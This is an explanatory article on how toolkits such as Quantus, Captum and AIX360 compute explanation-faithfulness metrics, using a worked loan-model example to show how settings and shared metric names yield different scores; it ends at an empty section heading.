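# Toolkits for evaluating AI explanations, and why the same metric scores differently in each

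## What an explanation metric computes

An explanation metric gives a numerical score to an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction. Researchers use these scores to choose between explanation methods, and software libraries such as Quantus and Captum compute them. Many metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on the input being explained. Different libraries may offer a metric under the same name but give the same explanation very different scores.

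### Rates and contributions

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on annual income (in tens of thousands of dollars), years of credit history and number of missed payments:

logit = 0.5 × income + 0.2 × history − 1.5 × missed payments − 4

The logit is the model's raw score for approval, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) converts it to a probability. An applicant who earns $60,000, has 20 years of credit history and has missed one payment scores 3 + 4 − 1.5 − 4 = 1.5, which gives an approval probability of about 82%.

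A feature attribution explains this prediction by giving each feature a number, φ, for its importance. One option is to use the weights, which are 0.5 for income, 0.2 for history and −1.5 for missed payments. These form a rate attribution, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature. In a nonlinear model, the rates come from the gradient, which is the slope of the output along each feature at the applicant's own values. Multiplying each rate by the feature's value gives 3 for income, 4 for history and −1.5 for missed payments. This is a contribution attribution, which measures how much of the output the feature's present value accounts for. Income has the highest rate, but history has the highest contribution.

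Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between rates and contributions with two investments. An extra dollar returns $1.05 in the first and $10 in the second, so the second has the higher rate. But an investor who puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second gets $105,000 of the final capital from the first and only $10,000 from the second. Ancona and colleagues call rates "local" attributions and contributions "global" attributions, while the survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) uses "sensitivity" and "salience" for much the same distinction. Rates also depend on units. If the bank recorded income in thousands of dollars, the weight of income would be 0.05, below that of history, but the contributions would not change.

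Common attribution methods fall on different sides of this distinction. Plain gradient saliency is a rate attribution. It takes the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel, often dropping the sign. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to images.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, a contribution attribution method. The user picks a baseline input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two inputs. Averaging matters where the model's output levels off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*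 (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the gradient is 0.034 but Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, returns 0.993.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected prediction, and averages each feature's shifts over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, this reduces to weight × (value − mean). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple, usually linear, model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input and uses the simple model's coefficients as the attribution.

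### Why there is no answer key

An analyst can check a house-price model's prediction against the price the house sold for, but there is usually no such reference for checking an explanation. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantus* that the field lacks both ground-truth data and an accepted definition of a correct explanation.

The second gap is deeper. Even though the loan model is fully visible, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can explain it differently. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives income, history and missed payments 3, 4 and −1.5. If the average applicant earns $40,000 and has 18 years of history and half a missed payment, SHAP gives 1, 0.4 and −0.75. Both sets of numbers are right, the first relative to an applicant with zeros everywhere and the second relative to the average applicant. The two methods can disagree even with the same baseline.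 For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input. Averaging over the orders in which inputs are added, as SHAP does, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed this case, acknowledge that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

Some methods partly substitute for a known correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which researchers plant a telltale word in the training text, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks that word near the top. This provides a correct answer only for the planted word. Comparing a heatmap with a box that a person drew around the object is easier, but it measures agreement with the box rather than with what the model relied on, which may have been the background.

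Perturbation tests check an explanation against changes in the model's output. Changing a feature should change the output if the feature matters to the prediction and leave it unchanged otherwise. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) disturbed regions of an image in order of relevance and in the reverse order, then measured the gap between the two resulting curves. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the tests now known as deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the important pixels step by step, and insertion gradually adds them to an empty or blurred image.

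Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to tests of this sort. An image with scattered pixels overwritten looks like nothing in the training data, so the score may fall just because the input is strange. They could not find an empirical test that separated this effect from a misbehaving model or a bad attribution. They added that this is less of a concern for linear and logistic models. The loan model is one of these, so strange inputs do not explain any of the problems below.

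### One deletion test, step by step

Take the contributions from gradient × input and let zero stand for a removed feature.

1. Rank the features from highest attribution to lowest: history (4), income (3), missed payments (−1.5).
2. Set history to zero and read the logit. It falls from 1.5 to −2.5.
3. Set income to zero as well. The logit falls to −5.5.
4. Set missed payments to zero too. The logit rises to −4, because that feature had counted against the applicant.
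5. Summarize the curve. The three readings average −4.

A lower average is better because a good ranking makes the output fall sharply early on. The gradient ranks income ahead of history, so its readings are −1.5, −5.5 and −4. These average −3.67, which is worse than the average for gradient × input.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves that for any linear model with zero as the replacement, ranking by weight × value gives the lowest possible deletion score, so the result in the example above was guaranteed. The paper sums the logits and the example averages them, but this doesn't change which ranking scores lowest.

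### The choices a definition leaves open

The instruction "remove the most important features and watch the output" is too vague to program. The test above depends on half a dozen more specific choices, which were made without justification. The table changes these choices one at a time, for the same applicant and the same two attributions. In every row, a lower score is better.

| Version of the deletion test | Gradient × input | Gradient |
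|---|---|---|
| As above: zero replacement, one feature per step, logit, signs kept, mean of readings | −4.00 | −3.67 |
| Average applicant's value as replacement | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Two features in the first step | −4.75 | −4.75 |
| Probability in place of logit | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| Signs dropped before ranking | −4.00 | −0.33 |
| Area under the curve, starting point included | −3.08 | −2.75 |

*What replaces a feature.* This choice reverses the result. Against the average applicant, the 20 years of history are nothing special and the income is, so the ranking that starts with income now wins. It is also SHAP's ranking, because SHAP measured from the same average. A test with zeros favors attributions that measure from zero, and a test with means favors attributions that measure from the mean. Picard and colleagues show that the value can drop out altogether: when the test adds random noise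 to a feature, only the weight decides the best order. (Their proof puts the largest weight first. The noise they use lies between 0 and 1 and so raises every feature on average, which means that the smallest weight should go first. The dependence on weight alone survives the correction.)

Studies remove features in different ways. The weather-model study *GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses the training mean, while *TabSHAP* (2026) deletes the feature's text from the model's input. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) defines three versions, which use zeros, uniform values and training means.

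The result also depends on which features are changed together. If the first step removes both history and income, the test can no longer tell the attributions apart. In a model with interactions, the ranking of features can also depend on whether they are changed one at a time or in combination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a credit model in which a short history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when both are present, while a delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5 on their own. Correcting either half of the combination removes the full 4, and correcting both removes no more. A one-at-a-time test therefore ranks these two features highest, while a Shapley calculation gives each of them 2 and ranks them lowest. For images, the equivalent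 choice is patch size. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with gray squares and found that the main subject stood out only when the squares were large.

*Logit or probability.* Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability of the class, and Picard and colleagues track the logit. Setting the applicant's income to zero always lowers the logit by 3. The probability of approval falls by 64 percentage points if income is zeroed first, but by only 7 if it is zeroed after history, when approval is already unlikely. A test on probabilities therefore gives most weight to changes near 50%. The time-series study instead records the classifier's accuracy over the whole test set.

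A metric's score can depend on whether the program keeps the attributions' signs when it ranks features. Ranking by absolute value changes the gradient's score from −3.67 to −0.33, because missed payments (−1.5) move to first place and removing them helps the applicant. Gradient × input happens to give the same order with and without signs, so its score doesn't change. Dropping signs is reasonable if "important" means "influential in either direction", but a test that rewards only a fall in the output then penalizes any attribution that correctly ranks a strong negative feature first.

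*How attributions are normalized.* Dividing all three attributions by the largest doesn't change their ranking, so the deletion score stays the same. It does affect metrics that compare sizes, such as infidelity, which is the mean squared difference between the output change an attribution predicts and the change observed. Gradient × input correctly predicts that zeroing history will lower the logit by 4, so the squared difference is 0. After division by 4, the attribution predicts a drop of 1, so the squared difference is 9.

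*How results are averaged.* Including the starting point and taking the area under the curve changes the result from −4.00 to −3.08. *GNN-VIEW* instead reports the average change in the prediction, usually called the area over the perturbation curve. For gradient × input with zeros as replacement, this average would be 5.5, where higher is better. The image study *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, and runs the evaluation with two kinds of perturbation because earlier work had found such scores sensitive to settings. A program then still has to combine its scores over many applicants or images.

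Quantus' *User guidelines* list the perturbation, the normalization and the treatment of signs as settings that usually affect results significantly. In the loan example, the perturbation changed the winner, the treatment of signs changed one score by more than 3 points, and normalization had no effect on the deletion score. How much a setting matters therefore depends on the metric and the attribution being tested.

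Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in a common form and find that they differ in which comparisons they make, which response they count in the explanation's favor, and how they combine the results. In their view, metrics that differ in these ways measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity more or less well. They are less certain about the replacement value, which could be part of what a metric measures or a detail of how it measures it, depending on the setting.

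Two programs that both offer a "deletion" score could return −3.67 and 0.48 for the same gradient, applicant and model, with no bug in either. When two programs share a metric's name but differ in these choices, it is unclear what their scores have in common.

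## What the toolkits contain and what their metric names mean

Researchers can take a deletion test from a toolkit, a software library that offers several explanation metrics for use on their own models and data. This saves them from writing the test themselves, but the toolkit's programmers have already made many of the choices that varied in the loan example.

### From a model to a score

Quantus is a Python library for evaluating explanations of neural networks. Hedström and colleagues introduce it with Pixel-Flipping, an image version of the deletion test. The user goes through four steps:

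1. Load a trained model, a batch of inputs and the class to explain for each input.
2. Compute an attribution for each input, or load attributions from an earlier run.
3. Create a metric object and choose its settings, as in `quantus.PixelFlipping(perturb_baseline="black", abs=True)`.
4. Apply the object to the model, inputs, classes and attributions. It returns the scores.

The line of code in step 3 turns removed pixels black and drops the attributions' signs before ranking them. Both choices affected scores in the loan example. Any setting the user omits takes a default value. By default, for example, Quantus's Sufficiency metric drops signs, normalizes each attribution by its maximum and treats the model's outputs as probabilities.

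Users can also swap in their own functions, such as a different way of removing pixels. Hedström and colleagues built the library this way because they think no single metric suits every task. When a metric runs, Quantus prints a warning that lists the settings likely to affect the result.

Some metrics need more than finished attributions. A robustness metric, for example, compares an input's explanation with those of slightly altered copies, so the user has to supply the explanation method as a function. Quantus has a built-in function for this, which mostly calls Captum, a library that computes explanations for PyTorch models.

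For larger comparisons, the user lists several metrics and several attribution methods, and the program averages each metric's scores over the inputs. The example in the Quantus paper, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, lists Max-Sensitivity twice, once with 10 random samples and once with 20, because each combination of settings counts as a separate metric. Readers therefore need the settings as well as the metric's name to know what the program computed.

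### Six categories of metric

Quantus sorts its metrics into six categories. Hedström and colleagues used these categories to compare Quantus with Captum, AIX360 (another explanation toolkit) and TorchRay (another PyTorch library). The last column below gives the number of metrics documented for Quantus 0.6.0, the current release.

| Category | Question | Captum | AIX360 | TorchRay | Quantus (2023 paper) | Quantus 0.6.0 |
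|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the features with high attributions affect the output more? | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | Does the explanation stay stable when the input changes slightly? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | Does the importance fall inside a region of interest, such as a box around an object? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Does the explanation rely on few features? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
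| Randomisation | Does the explanation change for a scrambled model or a different class? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | Does the explanation have a required formal property? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 | 1 | 27 | 37 |

Captum's two metrics are infidelity and a measure of sensitivity. AIX360's are faithfulness and monotonicity. According to AIX360's *Metrics*, faithfulness is the correlation between the features' attributions and the effects of removing those features, and monotonicity checks whether the model's output keeps rising as features are added back to an empty input.

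Quantus has more than ten times as many metrics as Captum or AIX360, which exist mainly to produce explanations and include metrics as an extra. The count also overstates the difference because some of the metrics in Quantus overlap. Three of its four randomisation metrics are versions of one test, which scrambles the model's parameters and checks whether the explanation changes. Region Perturbation is Pixel-Flipping with patches instead of single pixels.

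### The 2023 inventory

Le, Nauta and colleagues surveyed a larger set of toolkits in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023). They searched GitHub on December 1, 2022 and found 48 repositories. They dropped those that had neither a paper nor an adequate description, then added candidates from a general web search and from the program of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Finally, they removed every toolkit without a metric for explanations. Of the 17 left, 12 are mainly for evaluating explanations and 5, including Captum and AIX360, are mainly for producing them. The search was not exhaustive, since TorchRay is in the Quantus comparison but not among the 17.

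These toolkits contained 86 different metrics. Two annotators labeled each metric by the kinds of data and explanation it handles and the qualities it tests, and brought in a third person when they could not agree. The qualities came from the "Co-12", a list of twelve criteria from an earlier review by Nauta and others.

Three of the twelve had plenty of metrics. They were correctness (the list's word for faithfulness), continuity (stability under slight changes) and coherence (agreement with what people know or expect). Four had only a few:

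- completeness, or how much of the model's behavior the explanation covers
- consistency, which includes whether a method gives the same explanation each time
- contrastivity, or how well the explanation separates the actual outcome from alternatives
- compactness, or how short the explanation is

No toolkit measured the other five: how complicated the feature interactions in an explanation are, how the explanation is laid out, whether it includes probabilities, whether it meets its users' needs, and how far users can interact with it. Le and colleagues suggest that some of these, such as user control, may suit user studies better than automatic metrics, which would partly explain why the toolkits omit them.

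Individual toolkits covered even fewer of the twelve criteria. Quantus covered the most, with six, while eight toolkits covered only one. Of the 86 metrics, 52 could score heatmaps and 51 could score lists of feature importances, but only 2 could score decision trees or rules. A researcher with a new kind of rule-based explanation therefore had almost no metrics to choose from in 2022.

In their survey, Le and colleagues also ran one metric in several toolkits and got very different results. In their inventory, they noticed that toolkits don't always call a metric by the name used in its original paper, which could help explain the differences.

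### What has changed since

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research literature on the evaluation of explainable AI (VXAI) instead of the software. It identifies 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations and sorts the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. The gap between the survey's 86 metrics and these 362 publications suggests that toolkits contain only part of what researchers have proposed, although the two figures count different things and were compiled about two years apart.

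The review replaces the twelve criteria with seven: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Fidelity covers both correctness and completeness, which Dembinsky and colleagues consider too entangled to test separately. They also point out that Quantus mixes two kinds of category. Faithfulness, robustness and complexity are qualities an explanation can have, while localisation, randomisation and axiomatic metrics are grouped by how they work. A metric's category therefore doesn't reliably show what it measures. Le and colleagues, for instance, count the test with scrambled parameters as a test of correctness, although Quantus lists it outside faithfulness.

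Since its paper appeared, Quantus has gained faster versions of five faithfulness metrics, including Pixel-Flipping and both metrics named Monotonicity. They arrived in version 0.6.0, around mid-2025. According to the notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, the developers compared the new code with the old over 30 random runs per sample. For metrics that involve chance, statistical tests showed strong agreement in more than 90% of cases. This is good evidence that the faster code does what the older Quantus code did, but the comparison did not test whether either version matches the papers that introduced the metrics.

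Other releases did change what a metric computes. Version 0.3.0 introduced a new default normalization because the old one treated positive and negative values differently. Version 0.3.2 corrected errors in IROF, a metric that removes segments of an image in order of importance. One of the errors was in how it counted the segments. The same line of code may therefore give different scores before and after one of these releases.

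Version 0.6.0 also added the first support for language models from the Hugging Face Transformers library. It covers models that assign a label to a text, such as a sentiment classifier. A chatbot's answer consists of many successive predictions, so a user would still have to decide which output to score. For explanations that trace a prediction back to training examples, the Quantus developers point users to a separate toolkit, quanda.

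Le and colleagues gave six of the 17 toolkits full marks for active maintenance in December 2022: Quantus, Captum, AIX360, InterpretDL, Shapash and Ablation. Full marks required numbered releases and regular code changes, including one within the last six months. Three toolkits scored zero. These marks are now four years old. In May 2026, a directory entry for Hedström and colleagues' Quantus repository showed 620 stars, 54 open issues and a last code change about nine months earlier. The directory had not refreshed the entry for seven months, so it could have missed later changes. If there were none, Quantus would have failed the survey's six-month test by May 2026.

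### Sufficiency

The metric called Sufficiency in Quantus follows a 2022 paper by Dasgupta and colleagues. It tests whether inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. If the explanation of an image is "contains zebra", the score is the probability that another image containing a zebra gets the same label. Two feature attributions are rarely identical, so Quantus treats them as the same explanation if the distance between them is below a threshold, which is 0.6 by default:

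sufficiency(x) = share of the inputs x′ with distance(φ(x), φ(x′)) < 0.6 that get the same predicted class as x

Higher scores are better.

DeYoung and colleagues gave the same name to a different metric, intended for explanations that pick out the important words in a text. Shanklin and colleagues write it as

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x^R)

Here R is the set of selected words, s is the probability of the predicted class, and x^R is the text with only the selected words. If those words are enough to support the prediction, the probability drops little, so lower scores are better. For a companion metric, comprehensiveness, the selected words are deleted and the rest are kept, and higher scores are better.

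The two metrics called sufficiency have little in common, as the loan model shows. To compute DeYoung's version here, we keep only the feature that the explanation ranks highest and set the others to zero. The gradient ranks income highest. With only income left, the logit is 3 − 4 = −1 and the probability of approval falls from 82% to 27%, for a score of 0.55. Gradient × input ranks history highest, which leaves a probability of 50% and a better (lower) score of 0.32.

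Dasgupta's version can score this applicant only by comparison with other applicants. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so every applicant gets the explanation 0.5, 0.2 and −1.5, whether the model approves them or not. If the model approves 60% of the others, the gradient's sufficiency for an approved applicant is 0.6. If it approved 90% of them because the pool was richer, the score would be 0.9, although the model and the explanation would be unchanged. DeYoung's score would still be 0.55.

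PyHealth, a library for machine learning in health care, also has a metric called Sufficiency. It follows DeYoung's idea but repeats the calculation with several percentages of the features kept and averages the results. Lower scores are better in PyHealth, so anyone who moves from it to Quantus and relies on the name will read the scores backward. BEExAI, another evaluation library, computes its own Sufficiency from a chosen fraction of the features and a baseline.

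Even a catalogue that sorts metrics by how they work can group different computations together. The online version of the VXAI review, hosted by the German research center DFKI, puts Dasgupta's metric in a group with a method that trains a second model to reconstruct the first model's internal activations from the explanation. That method's score depends on how good the predictions from the reconstruction are. Both procedures test whether an explanation is enough to recover the outcome, but their scores would not be comparable.

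### Monotonicity

Quantus contains two metrics named Monotonicity. The first comes from the AIX360 paper by Arya and colleagues. It starts from a baseline input, puts the features back one by one in order of attribution, and returns True if the output rises throughout. The second, by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, makes each feature (or group of features) uncertain in turn and measures how uncertain the prediction becomes. Its score, from −1 to 1, is the rank correlation between these uncertainties and the attributions' absolute values.

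No attribution can pass the first test for the loan applicant, because the missed payment counts against approval and restoring that feature lowers the output wherever it comes in the order. The result is False even for gradient × input, which gives every feature's contribution exactly. The second metric avoids this problem because it ignores signs. Setting a feature to zero moves the logit by 4 for history, 3 for income and 1.5 for missed payments. If we use these changes as a simple stand-in for the uncertainty, the correlation is 1, because the absolute values of gradient × input have the same order.

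Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* applies both metrics to the same Integrated Gradients explanations of an image classifier. The first returns True for all twenty, while the second returns correlations from −0.66 to 0.92, seven of them negative. The first run uses a black baseline and 224 pixels per step, and the second uses random values and 3,136 pixels per step, so the tutorial cannot show how much of the contrast comes from the metrics' definitions. Still, a user who reports "monotonicity" for these explanations could report either a perfect result or a very mixed one. The perfect result is surprising, because each image took 224 steps and a single fall would have returned False.

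BEExAI's Monotonicity is a third metric with that name, and it returns a fraction. According to its documentation, it adds the features from least to most important and counts how often a step changes the output by at least as much as the step before. For the loan applicant and gradient × input, the approval probability would change by −0.01, then 0.07, then 0.74. Each change is larger than the last, so the score should be 1.

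The code differs from the documentation. It adds the most important feature first and records the gap between each prediction and the full one. Reversing the order and tracking the gap would largely cancel out in a model without interactions, but the first number in the code's sequence is the prediction for the empty input, not its gap. With approval as the class of interest, the sequence is 0.02, 0.32, −0.13 and 0, and only one of the two comparisons succeeds, so the score is 0.5.

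### Sensitivity and consistency

Le and colleagues give Sensitivity in Captum and Avg-Sensitivity in Quantus as an example of one metric under two names. Captum's *Metrics* contradicts this. The function there is `sensitivity_max`, and it returns a maximum. It makes slightly altered copies x′ of the input, explains each one, and computes

max-sensitivity(x) = the largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖ over the copies

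where ‖·‖ is the size of an attribution, by default the square root of its summed squares. An average takes the mean of the same ratios. If nine copies change the explanation by 1% and a tenth changes it by 50%, the maximum is 0.5 and the average is 0.059. The heading in Captum's documentation is simply "Sensitivity", which may be how the mistake came about.

The proper counterpart in Quantus is Max-Sensitivity, but by default Captum draws 10 copies and changes each input value by at most 0.02, while Quantus draws 200 copies with a noise bound of 0.2. Both differences tend to raise the Quantus score, since larger changes to the input usually change the explanation more, and the maximum over 200 copies is likely to be higher than the maximum over 10. The number of copies would matter much less for an average, which doesn't tend to rise as copies are added.

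Quantus also has a metric called SensitivityN, which belongs to a different category from Max-Sensitivity: faithfulness. It measures the correlation between the summed attributions of a set of features and the change in output when those features change. A higher score is better for SensitivityN but worse for Max-Sensitivity.

"Consistency" is even less specific:

- In Quantus, it is the probability that inputs with the same explanation have the same predicted label. The one-line description of Sufficiency in the same documentation is almost identical, yet one metric counts as robustness and the other as faithfulness.
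- In the VXAI catalogue of DFKI, it is whether a method gives the same explanation when it runs repeatedly on the same input and model.
- In Shapash, a toolkit for tabular data, Le and colleagues classify it as a measure of agreement between different explanation methods.

A method without any randomness always passes the repetition test, but it can still do badly on the other two.

One metric can also go by two names. AIX360 has "faithfulness" and Quantus has "Faithfulness Estimate", and both toolkits cite a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. AIX360's documentation refers to removing features "incrementally", which suggests that each removal adds to the last, but Le and colleagues classify the metric as one that deletes features one at a time. If features interact in the model, the two procedures can give different correlations.

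### Unverified implementations

The Quantus paper describes the library's contents as "reference metrics". The library's own documentation is more cautious. It warns that the original authors have not verified the implementations, and that differences from the originals are likely. Quantus gives three reasons:

- Most authors do not publish their source code.
- Some papers lack a mathematical definition of the metric.
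- Some papers leave out how the authors chose the settings.

Programmers have to guess how to fill these gaps, and two careful programmers can guess differently. The documentation separately warns that the metrics may not measure what their inventors claim. Its example is the use of entropy to measure an explanation's complexity. For gradient × input in the loan example, the entropy is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three features, because the three contributions are of broadly similar size. Even a perfect implementation of the formula would not show whether a loan officer would find three numbers complex.

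The three reasons do not apply equally to every metric. Infidelity's original paper gives a formula, its original code is public, and Captum's documentation links to both, so programmers who implement the metric have much less to guess.

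## One formula in five programs: the infidelity metric

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as

infidelity(φ) = E[ (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Here E is an average over many perturbations. The other terms are:

- f(x) is the model's output for the original input x, such as the logit of one class.
- I is a perturbation, with one number per feature, and x − I is the changed input.
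- f(x) − f(x − I) is the observed change, written Δ below. It is positive if the output falls.
- I·φ is the predicted change, written p below. To get it, the program multiplies each feature's perturbation by that feature's attribution and adds up the results.

Infidelity is therefore the mean of (p − Δ)², and lower is better.

Yeh and colleagues generalized a test by Ancona and colleagues (SensitivityN in Quantus) by replacing its correlation with a squared error and removing most of the limits on the perturbation. They suggest perturbations such as replacing the whole input with a baseline, replacing only some features, adding noise to the baseline and drawing from several baselines.

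Which attribution scores best depends on the kind of perturbation. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient is best when the perturbation moves one feature by a tiny amount. If the perturbation sets random groups of features to zero, with the right probability for each group size, multiplying the best attribution by the input gives the Shapley values that SHAP estimates.

Their experiments followed the same pattern. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they removed random squares and scored several methods. A method they had built to minimize infidelity for this perturbation scored 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients. When they switched to SHAP's own perturbation, SHAP scored best.

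They also compared the metric with people's judgment. They trained two models on pictures that put a bird or frog next to a caption, so that one model relied only on the image and the other only on the caption. Sixteen participants looked at explanations and guessed which half a model relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that had zero infidelity, and 47–53% of the time, about chance, with three others whose infidelities ranged from 0.35 to 0.55. This supports the metric less than it appears to, because the zero-infidelity explanation was optimized for a perturbation that removed the left or right half of the picture, and participants were asked which half the model relied on.

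### The same perturbation as a difference or a mask

A program can record the same perturbation in two ways, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two attributions. For example, the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 for the input x = (1, 4). The test sets one feature to zero at a time, which lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 4 for x₂. The two attributions are the gradient, (3, 1), which is a rate attribution, and gradient × input, (3, 4), which is a contribution attribution.

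If I is the actual difference in the input, it equals (1, 0) when x₁ is set to zero and (0, 4) when x₂ is. A program can instead use a mask with a 1 for each feature that changed and a 0 for the rest, which gives (1, 0) for x₁ and (0, 1) for x₂. The model receives the same changed inputs either way, so the observed changes in its output stay the same and only the changes predicted from the explanation differ.

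| | x₁ set to zero | x₂ set to zero | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed change | 3 | 4 | |
| Gradient, I as difference | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, I as difference | 3 | 16 | 72 |
| Gradient, I as mask | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Gradient × input, I as mask | 3 | 4 | 0 |

With differences, the gradient is perfect and gradient × input looks terrible. With masks, gradient × input is perfect and the gradient is wrong.

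The cause is a mismatch of units. The gradient is a rate, so the program has to multiply it by the amount removed from the feature. Gradient × input is a contribution, which already includes that multiplication. Pairing gradient × input with a difference therefore counts the value of x₂ twice (1 × 4 × 4 = 16), and pairing the gradient with a mask leaves it out. The x₁ column never changes because x₁ equals 1, so a test on features with values near 1 could miss the problem.

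### Captum's rule for choosing between them

*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule that prevents the mismatch: rate attributions take real-valued perturbations, and contribution attributions take 0/1 masks. Its rate attributions include saliency, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) and Grad-CAM (a heatmap method for image models). Integrated Gradients is normally a contribution attribution, but it becomes a rate attribution if the user turns off its final multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline.

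With this rule, the gradient and gradient × input both score 0 in the example. A short calculation shows that such ties are general. If z is the mask and the test replaces features with zero, the difference is z × x, feature by feature. Then

(z × x)·φ = z·(x × φ)

The left side is the prediction of a rate attribution paired with a difference, and the right side is the prediction of the matching contribution attribution paired with a mask. The two sides are always equal, so the two attributions get the same score. The rule therefore removes the reversal, but it also means that a user can't use infidelity to decide whether to report the gradient or gradient × input. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing rate and contribution attributions separately, because the two kinds capture different aspects of the model.

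Captum includes a helper function that applies the rule. The user writes a function that returns the changed input x′, and the helper works out I. For rate attributions it uses x − x′. For contribution attributions it uses

I = (x − x′) / (x − baseline)

If x′ has the baseline's value for some features and the original value for the rest, the division gives a mask of ones and zeros. If x′ is the input with noise added, the division gives fractions and undoes the multiplication that turned a rate into a contribution.

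The user still has to specify the kind of attribution. Captum checks that the attribution has the same shape as the input, but it can't detect a wrong pairing of attribution and perturbation, so it returns a score without an error. A user can easily make this mistake by copying the example in Captum's documentation, which correctly pairs saliency with random noise, and swapping in Integrated Gradients with its default setting.

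### The scaling factor β

An explanation can have the right proportions but the wrong scale. Multiplying the gradient by 10 gives (30, 10), which still gives x₁ three times the weight of x₂ per unit. But its predictions are ten times too large, and its infidelity rises from 0 to 1,012.5 with differences and from 4.5 to 382.5 with masks. Anyone who cares only about relative importance would not want scale to affect the score.

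The scaling factor β removes the effect of size. It multiplies the attribution by whatever number makes its predictions fit the observed changes best. The score after multiplication is

E[(βp − Δ)²] = β²E[p²] − 2βE[pΔ] + E[Δ²]

As a function of β, this is a parabola that opens upward. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

β = E[pΔ] / E[p²]

Putting this value back into the score gives

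scaled infidelity = E[Δ²] − E[pΔ]² / E[p²]

Multiplying the attribution by 10 multiplies both E[pΔ]² and E[p²] by 100, so the score stays the same. The gradient and ten times the gradient now both score 0 with differences and 4.05 with masks.

The score of 4.05 comes from predictions of 3 and 1 and observed changes of 3 and 4. E[pΔ] is (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5, E[p²] is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and E[Δ²] is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. So β is 6.5/5 = 1.3, and the score is 12.5 − 42.25/5 = 4.05. The same steps for gradient × input with differences give a β of about 0.28 and reduce its score from 72 to about 2.45.

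| | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, without β | 0 | 72 |
| Difference, with β | 0 | 2.45 |
| Mask, without β | 4.5 | 0 |
| Mask, with β | 4.05 | 0 |

The scores are much closer together, but the reversal remains. Switching between rates and contributions multiplies each feature by its own value (1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂), which cannot be undone by multiplying them all by the same number.

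Scaling also caps the score at E[Δ²], which is 12.5 here, because the formula subtracts a term that can't be negative. An attribution of all zeros scores 12.5 with or without β, so the unscaled score of 72 for gradient × input was nearly six times worse than the score for all zeros.

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, used Captum's infidelity metric to compare thousands of settings for attribution methods. Some settings made LIME give every feature an importance of nearly zero, and infidelity ranked these empty explanations below all other LIME results. Iselborn and colleagues object to this ranking because users can easily spot an empty explanation, whereas one that looks plausible but is wrong can mislead them.

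β has less welcome effects too. Nothing in the formula requires it to be positive, so an attribution with every sign reversed gets the same score as the original. In the example, (−3, −1) scores a perfect 0 with differences, although it has both effects backward. If the test uses only one perturbation, β can always fit it exactly, and any attribution that predicts some change scores 0. β also hides errors in size that may matter. Integrated Gradients, for example, should add up to the difference in output from the baseline, and a scaled score can't reveal whether it does.

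Whether β belongs to the metric depends on which part of the original work a programmer follows. Yeh and colleagues don't include it in their definition, but in their appendix on experimental settings they mention "optimal scaling" before calculating infidelity, to make comparisons between methods fair. InterpretDL, a toolkit for PaddlePaddle models, applies β because the original code does. Its documentation describes β as missing from the paper, although the appendix mentions the scaling.

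### What the programs compute

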